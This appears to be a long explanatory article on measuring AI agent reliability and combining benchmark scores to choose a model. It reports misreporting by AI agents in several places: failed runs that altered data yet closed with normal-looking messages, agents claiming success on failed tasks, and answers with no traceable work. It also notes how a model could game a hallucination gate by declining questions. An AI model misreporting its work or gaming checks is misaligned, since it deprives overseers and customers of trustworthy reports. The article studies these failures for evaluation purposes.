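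Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi K3, higher than the 13% in the table, because they used the simpler estimate. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate counts only tasks solved all 20 times, so it can't separate weaker models that never achieve this. The simpler estimate can, but it gives a task solved 19 times out of 20 a pass^20 of 36%. The paper's 47.5% for Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks that model solved all 20 times, although the simpler estimate should be higher. The task counts are therefore safer for comparing models.

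Checking results and retrying may be harder than pass@k suggests. In an analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% had changed some data and ended with an apparently normal closing message. A company would have to inspect its records, rather than read the agent's report, to notice these failures. Retrying also doesn't undo mistakes from the first attempt, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

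The models ran at medium effort, so their order could be different at maximum effort. The simulated user's wording also varied between runs, so the test measures whether an agent can cope with different phrasing as well as whether it performs consistently. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the simulated user's follow-up messages in a sample for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. The judges flagged 1.7% of these messages in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4, so the test may have been slightly harder for GPT-5.4.

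Training can make a model more dependable without widening the range of tasks it can solve. Milletarì and Kundu compared a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after further training on similar tasks. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 52% to 61%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts didn't change significantly.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

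Rabanser and colleagues treat repeating a success as only part of reliability, which they measure with twelve metrics across four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources on each run. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded. Predictability is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

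The study tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, a customer-service test. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Part of this lag may come from the way they measure consistency of results:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

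The consistency formula gives 1 for a task that a model always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. If an older model never solves a hard task and a newer one solves it half the time, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though no buyer would prefer the older model. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. With only five runs per task, the score is also too high on average for tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A task solved 80% of the time should score 0.36 but would average 0.49.

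A single overall score also hides which component is weak. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. The model's robustness is 0.95 and 0.97, while its consistency is 0.61 and 0.84. The overall score includes robustness to tool failures and format changes, which was already close to its maximum for most models.

The separate results are more useful to a buyer than the overall trend. Many models still lose accuracy when someone rewords the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better, but on GAIA it is no better at distinguishing the tasks they complete from those they fail. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average, but a buyer can't use it to decide which results to check.

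The contrast between Astra and Kimi K3 on Thinkingbox is stronger evidence that reliability and capability can differ.

### Passes that don't hold up

Most published results can't show whether a pass would happen again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to scores that benchmarks had already recorded, and a recorded pass had to clear all four. They reran the grader on the saved output, looked for evidence that the agent had worked out its answer, compared the agent's final report with what it had done, and repeated the task five times.

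On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes did so (23%). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of 180 did (42%). Each figure covers five agents, with too few passes per agent to rank them.

Instability was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes gave mixed results over five runs. On Agents' Last Exam, which also awards partial scores, the share of tasks that moved between pass, partial and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recorded passes tended to do worse when repeated, and recorded failures better. These changes nearly cancelled out over all tasks, so the average score was about right even though many individual passes were partly due to luck.

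The stability check rejects a pass if the agent fails any of five runs, which will happen 23% of the time even for an agent with a 95% chance of passing the task. With 20 runs this rises to 64%, so testers can't compare shares of unstable tasks from studies with different numbers of runs. Five runs also give an uncertain result. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice with the same settings, results varied on 25% of 87 tasks the first time and 46% of a 50-task subset the second time. A buyer learns more from the success rate on each task than from a label of stable or unstable.

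The other checks found problems that repetition can't detect. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most stable agent on Agents' Last Exam, but in 49 of 97 runs it produced answers with no traceable work. The researchers examined all 49 by hand and agreed that the work was missing each time. Agents also reported success on tasks they had failed, and the number of runs where this happened ranged from 17 of 97 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet. These are false answers about the agent's own work, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test.

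Two of the checks rely partly on an AI judge, but most of the rejections don't depend on the judge. Rerunning the grader and repeating the task alone rejected 50 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can't show that a model is more reliable than the benchmark's answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will have a pass^k of 95% however large k is. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". The best models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems in these sets. Errors in the original tests had helped to hide those failures.

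The tests used for agents have similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier study had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in them. Accuracy was clearly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set, and predictability improved for almost every agent. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, possibly because the formula still counts an agent as perfectly consistent if it gives the same correct answer on every run and is always marked wrong.

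Errors in the answer key distort hallucination rates most for the best models. If 2% of the answers in AA-Omniscience's key were wrong, a model that knew every answer would be marked wrong only on those questions, and because it would have answered all of them rather than abstaining, its hallucination rate would be 100%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, about a quarter of the apparent false answers could be marking errors, compared with less than a tenth for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions for version 1.1, which should have reduced the problem.

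Random errors matter more as the number of runs grows. Thinkingbox counts technical faults, such as a lost connection to the model, as failures. If 1% of runs had such a fault, a perfect agent would complete all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks. A permanently wrong answer key instead makes a task impossible to pass except by making the matching mistake. Kimi K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never solved are almost certainly solvable.

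## Setting a pass mark and combining scores into a choice

A buyer with scores for several subjects and for reliability has to combine them into one decision. The usual way is a weighted average, in which good scores on some tests make up for a bad score on another. A reliability gate instead rules out any model below the minimum reliability score, however well it does elsewhere, and the buyer compares only the models that pass.

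### How the Intelligence Index counts false answers

Artificial Analysis calculates version 5 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests in four equal categories:

| Category | Components and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
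| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience accuracy 10%, AA-Omniscience non-hallucination 5%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The non-hallucination score is 100 minus the hallucination rate.

These weights reflect one company's judgement of typical use, and a buyer can change them. A buyer that does no scientific work could drop the science category. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra would then grow from 1 point to about 3.6, because Astra is ahead on both science tests. The 3.6 figure is approximate, partly because Astra's CritPt score is from a high-effort run and its index score is from a maximum-effort run.

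### A choice that depends on the method

Suppose that at the end of October 2026 a company is choosing between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to answer factual questions from memory. Opus scores 58 on the index and Argon 50. Their hallucination rates are 50% and 4%, so their non-hallucination scores are 50 and 96. At a weight of 5%, this 46-point difference adds only 2.3 points to Argon's index score relative to Opus's, and Opus still leads by 8 points.

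A gate that requires a hallucination rate below 20% reverses the choice, because Opus fails and Argon passes. Any mark above 4% and no higher than 50% gives the same result.

A weighted average can also favour Argon if non-hallucination counts for enough. Taking the non-hallucination component out of each index score gives the average of everything else:

Opus: (58 − 0.05 × 50)/0.95 = 58.4

Argon: (50 − 0.05 × 96)/0.95 = 47.6

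Opus is therefore 10.8 points ahead on the rest. If non-hallucination has weight w and the other components share what remains in their current proportions, the models tie when:

46w = 10.8(1 − w), so w = 10.8/56.8 = 19%

The weight would have to almost quadruple. Because the published index scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 21%.

The effort settings need checking before anyone relies on this comparison. Both of Opus's figures come from maximum effort and both of Argon's from high effort, so each model's figures describe a single configuration. Effort labels from different providers aren't comparable, so the difference in labels isn't a problem. Running Opus at low effort in practice would invalidate the comparison. Artificial Analysis gives that configuration an index score of 35, so Argon would win without any gate.

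The company also has to say what the 20% is a percentage of. Opus gave false answers to half of the questions it missed, but to only about 17% of all questions, so it would pass a gate that limited false answers to less than 20% of all questions.

### Starting from the cost of an error

A mark of 20% is easy to remember, but nothing about the company's work led to it. A better starting point is the harm that a false answer does. Suppose a correct answer saves the company $5 of staff time, a false one costs it $45, and staff deal with declined questions at the normal cost. If f is the share of false answers among the answers a model gives, the model breaks even when:

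5(1 − f) = 45f, so f = 10%

A model above that mark costs the company more than having no model. Ignoring partly correct answers, about 21% of Opus's answers on AA-Omniscience were false, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger Google model the company could also consider. Over 1,000 such questions, Opus would lose the company about $4,500 and Carbon would save it about $900.

Argon's result depends on its accuracy, and we know from the published scores only that this is 48% or less. At 48%, about 4% of its answers would be false and it would save about $1,500. At 30%, about 9% would be false and it would save only $240. Argon beats Carbon if it gets more than 39% of the questions right, so the company should find out Argon's accuracy before choosing between them.

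When costs add up this simply, the company can calculate each model's value and choose the model with the highest. The gate is then useful only for quickly discarding models that are worse than using no model. A gate is easier to justify when good results can't compensate for the harm, as when a law sets a limit or a payment can't be reversed, or when nobody can put a credible price on a failure. The company then has to decide how many failures are tolerable, which is hard. With a weighted average, it would still make that decision when it chose the weight, but the decision would be harder to see.

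### Making the confidence bound pass

A model whose true failure rate is above the mark can still score below it by luck. Requiring the upper confidence bound to be below the mark makes such a pass unlikely. Gemini 4 Carbon missed about 1,240 questions on AA-Omniscience, so its hallucination rate of 11% has a standard error of about 0.9 points and a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 12.5%. With that bound, it easily passes a mark of 20% but shouldn't pass one of 12%.

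For rare failures, the most useful case is a test with no failures. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that didn't appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 460 clean trials.

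A test this strict also rejects many good models. The rows below all give a model that fails exactly 1% of the time a 5% chance of passing, which is the rate of false passes. The last two columns show how often better models pass:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Passes if the true failure rate is 0.5% | Passes if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
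| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | over 99% |

With 299 trials, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of being rejected. Allowing one failure and running 473 trials cuts this to 8%. A model that fails 0.5% of the time also meets the requirement, but even 1,049 trials would reject it more than 40% of the time. Whether the extra trials are worth paying for depends on what the company loses by rejecting a good model. The company must fix the number of trials in advance, because a tester who keeps adding trials until a model passes will let through too many bad ones.

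The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester notices every failure. Running 15 tasks 20 times each gives 300 runs, but they are weak evidence about a sixteenth task. If 300 independent trials without a failure are split equally among five kinds of work, each kind has only 60, and the upper bound for each kind is 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to agents, because Li and colleagues found that a failed run can end with an apparently normal message.

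A company that tests ten models also needs the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by ten and raises the requirement to about 530 clean trials. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses a less strict correction. It ranks the models by the strength of the evidence, then tests the first at 5% divided by the number of models, the second at 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until a model fails.

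The gate used by Shihab and colleagues is a floor, a score that at least 90% of a model's responses should reach. They proposed a floor for each of 24 model configurations using 4,000 prompts, then tested the floors on 2,500 new ones. Over 500 repetitions, the selected model's floor was correct 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. The method selected nothing in 2.4% of cases. They also describe a simpler version that picks the model with the best average score among those that clear a fixed floor, which is a reliability gate followed by a capability ranking. A jury of five AI models supplied the scores, so the guarantee covers the scores the jury would give on similar prompts, not how much harm the responses would do.

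### Easy tests as gates

A test that no longer separates the best models can still work as a gate, because a gate only has to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If a company needs 95% accuracy on routine mathematics, a model that scores 98% on 500 questions passes, because the lower confidence bound on its accuracy is about 97%.

If every leading model passes, the gate doesn't help choose between them. It is still worth running on the exact service the company will buy, because a cheaper model, a lower effort setting or a host that cuts off long answers could cause a failure. New or private questions are best for this.

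Errors in the answer key limit how strict the pass mark can be. On a hard test like GDP.pdf, where the best model passes about 35% of the tasks, a mark of 50% would exclude every model. That may be the right result if the company needs answers it can use unchecked, but then it should conclude that no model is ready instead of lowering the mark until one passes.

### Gates inside a score

Some benchmarks apply a gate to each task. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on business software, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a guardrail (a rule about what it must not do). The blocking checks in FrontierCode 2.0 work the same way.

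The legal test Harvey LAB-AA, where a serious invented claim reduces a task's score to zero, shows how much this can change a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives these results:

| Model, at maximum effort | Criteria met | Serious invented claims per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
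| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria of the four but scores well below Astra. Over the 120 tasks, it made about 200 serious invented claims and Astra about 7. The gate probably explains much of the difference in their scores, though all-pass scoring also matters.

However, a gate on each task doesn't exclude a model, because the tester still averages over tasks and success on one makes up for a violation on another. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent that always reaches its objectives but breaks a guardrail in 22% of tasks would score 78%, the same as an agent that never breaks a guardrail but reaches only 78% of its objectives. A company that can't tolerate violations should therefore set its own gate on the violation rate.

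### Three objections to gates

The first objection is that a gate can exclude a model over a tiny difference. With a mark of 20%, a model at 19.9% stays in and one at 20.1% is out, although a test couldn't tell them apart. Requiring the confidence bound to pass moves the cutoff but doesn't remove the problem. A company can reduce it by allowing three results. A model passes if its whole interval is below the mark, fails if the whole interval is above, and otherwise gets more trials. The company should also check whether a slightly different mark would change the final choice, which it wouldn't in the Opus and Argon example. If harm rises gradually with the failure rate, calculating the expected cost is better than using any mark.

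Gaming is a more serious problem for a gate on the hallucination rate, because a model can pass by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, the very small model with a rate of 1%, would pass almost any mark, though the capability ranking would eliminate it if a stronger model also passed. A developer could exploit the same weakness with a strong model. If Opus declined a random 34% of the questions, its correct answers per 1,000 questions would fall from 653 to 430 and its false ones from 173 to 114. Its hallucination rate would fall from 50% to 20%, although it would be no better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

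The share of false answers among the answers given is a better basis for a gate, because declining at random leaves it at 21%. A model could still lower this share by answering only the easiest questions, so the company should also require a minimum number of correct answers, which makes it much harder to pass by declining.

A gate can also test the wrong thing. AA-Omniscience measures recall without documents, and GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate on it is 59%, well over the 20% mark. On Harvey LAB-AA, where models work from source files, Astra makes very few serious invented claims. A law firm that used the AA-Omniscience gate would reject one of the best models for its work. A gate should measure the failure that worries the buyer, under the conditions in which the model will be used. For a system that answers from documents, that means checking its answers against those documents.

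### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

After the gate, the buyer has to compare the remaining models on several tests. Averaging scores takes into account the size of each gap between models, but a test on which scores vary widely has more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose model A scores 70 and 50 on two tests and model B scores 60 and 58, so A leads on average, 60 to 59. If the first test's designers double its length by adding questions that both models solve, the scores on it become 85 and 80. B then leads, 69 to 67.5, although each test still ranks the models in the same order.

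Removing easy questions has a similar effect. On CritPt v2, it probably widened Astra's lead over Opus by about 5 points. Since the test makes up 10% of the index, that alone would shift the index by half a point in Astra's favour.

Changing the tests has a larger effect. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis. On version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable was outside the top three, so it scored 55 at most.

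Averaging ranks avoids the problem of scale, but it treats a lead of one point the same as a lead of 30. The result can also depend on models that the buyer would never choose. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
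| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

With three models, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, for ten wins. B beats C on seven and A on three, so it ties A at ten. Adding D gives A six more wins and B nine more, so B leads 19 to 16. The paper gives A 17 wins, but B still leads. Adding D does not change the order of A, B and C on any task, and D never beats B.

This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting that Zhang and Hardt apply to benchmarks. If the tasks can rank three or more models in any order, no method that uses only ranks can meet all of these conditions:

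- If every task puts one model ahead of another, so does the final ranking.
- No single task decides the final ranking by itself.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

Averages of scores meet the third condition, because a new model leaves the others' averages unchanged, but they are sensitive to scale.

Zhang and Hardt measured how serious such problems are on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks. They compared each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs between its tasks, with how far irrelevant changes could move the final ranking. These changes included adding weaker models to a ranking or random labels to a task. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to such changes, and none had a better balance of diversity and stability than a mixture of purely random rankings and one repeated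 task, which is perfectly stable.

Their measure looks for the most disruptive changes, so ordinary updates should be less disruptive, and the models they studied are several generations old. But the result applies directly to a buyer who picks different tests to cover mathematics, knowledge and long-form work. The more differently those tests rank the models, the more the overall winner depends on how the buyer combines the results. Weighting scores according to the buyer's own work is usually better than combining ranks, since the buyer can at least explain the weights. Ranks make sense mainly when the tests have scales that can't sensibly be added, such as a percentage and a chess-style rating.

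### Keeping every undominated model

A buyer can put off choosing weights by first removing the dominated models. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. These were the figures for four models in mid-November 2026, except that Argon's index score is from October:

| Model and effort level | Intelligence Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
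| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | 4% |

Carbon scores better than Opus on both measures, so Opus drops out however much weight the buyer gives to false answers. Carbon's one-point lead on the index could be noise, but its hallucination rate is so much lower that it would still be the better choice if the two models were about equal in capability. The other three models remain candidates. With a gate at 20%, the buyer would choose Carbon and give up two index points compared with Astra, whereas choosing Argon over Opus in October meant giving up eight. A weighted average would also favour Carbon over Astra if non-hallucination had a weight of about 9% or more.

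Cost can be another measure. In October, Opus scored 58 at $10.04 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 scored no more than 55 at $13.04, so Opus dominated Fable on these two measures. Artificial Analysis found that by November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost.

This method becomes less useful as the buyer adds measures, because a model that leads on any one of them can't be dominated. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the October index, so at least those six would remain after a comparison on all nine. The method works best with two or three measures, such as capability, reliability and cost.

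A buyer might also use more than one model. *The Capability Frontier* studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated the best performance achievable at each cost by combining models and repeated runs. It estimated that this approach could match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. A buyer would get savings like that only if it could reliably decide which model should answer each question, or which of several answers to accept.

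### Why the winner's score is too high

The model with the highest measured score is usually worse than that score suggests. Suppose ten models would each solve 60% of a very large set of questions, and each takes a different random test of 100. Their scores will vary by luck, and the highest of the ten will be about 67% or 68% on average. The expected score of that model on a new test is still 60%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Giving every model the same questions reduces the effect, because an unusually easy or hard set then affects them all similarly, but doesn't remove it.

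In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score is inflated by resampling each benchmark. They drew many smaller random sets of its tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess down to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It was largest on a LiveBench instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where correcting for it lowered the top score from 86.8% to 82.9%.

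On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and 173 entries, correcting for inflation lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. Each came first in about 30% of the resampled rankings, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that they couldn't rank from the benchmark results. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation.

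They checked the correction by choosing the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Across the benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The correction works less well for a single leaderboard than for an average of many. In simulations where the true scores were known, it removed most of the average inflation, but the typical error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. Halving the inflation by enlarging the test takes about four times as many tasks.

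The correction matters most when a buyer compares the winner with a fixed standard. A model that came first with 81% might miss an 80% pass mark on new questions. The correction matters less for choosing between models, because the runners-up's scores are often inflated too. On SWE-bench Verified, it cuts the third entry's gap to the leaders from 0.4 points to 0.1. It doesn't account for contamination or luck in the models' answers, which can inflate a top score further.

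### Trying the shortlist on the buyer's own work

By this stage the company should have two or three models that pass the gate and that no other candidate dominates. The last step is to try them on its own tasks. Before seeing any results, it should write down the pass mark, the scoring rule, the number of tasks and what it will do if every model fails. Even the strongest models can all fail, as six did when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's work. Each model should run with the effort level, tools and software that the company will use, and the graders shouldn't know which model produced each result.

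Many companies can afford a trial of 90 tasks drawn at random from their recent work. They could use 60 tasks to choose a model and the other 30 to score the winner again, which gives an estimate free of the winner's curse. With 60 tasks, a paired comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 17 points or more. If the models are closer than that, a company can treat them as tied and either take the cheaper one or break the tie using their scores on the most relevant public benchmarks.

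The trial gives only limited evidence about rare failures. If the winner makes no serious mistake on any of the 90 tasks, its failure rate could still be about 3%, or slightly more because the company picked the winner partly on 60 of those tasks. A company that needs a rate below 1% has to run several hundred more trials or have people check the model's work during its first months of use. Those checks can count towards the 300 clean trials if the tasks are typical and the model and its settings stay the same, but the count starts again if the provider updates the model.
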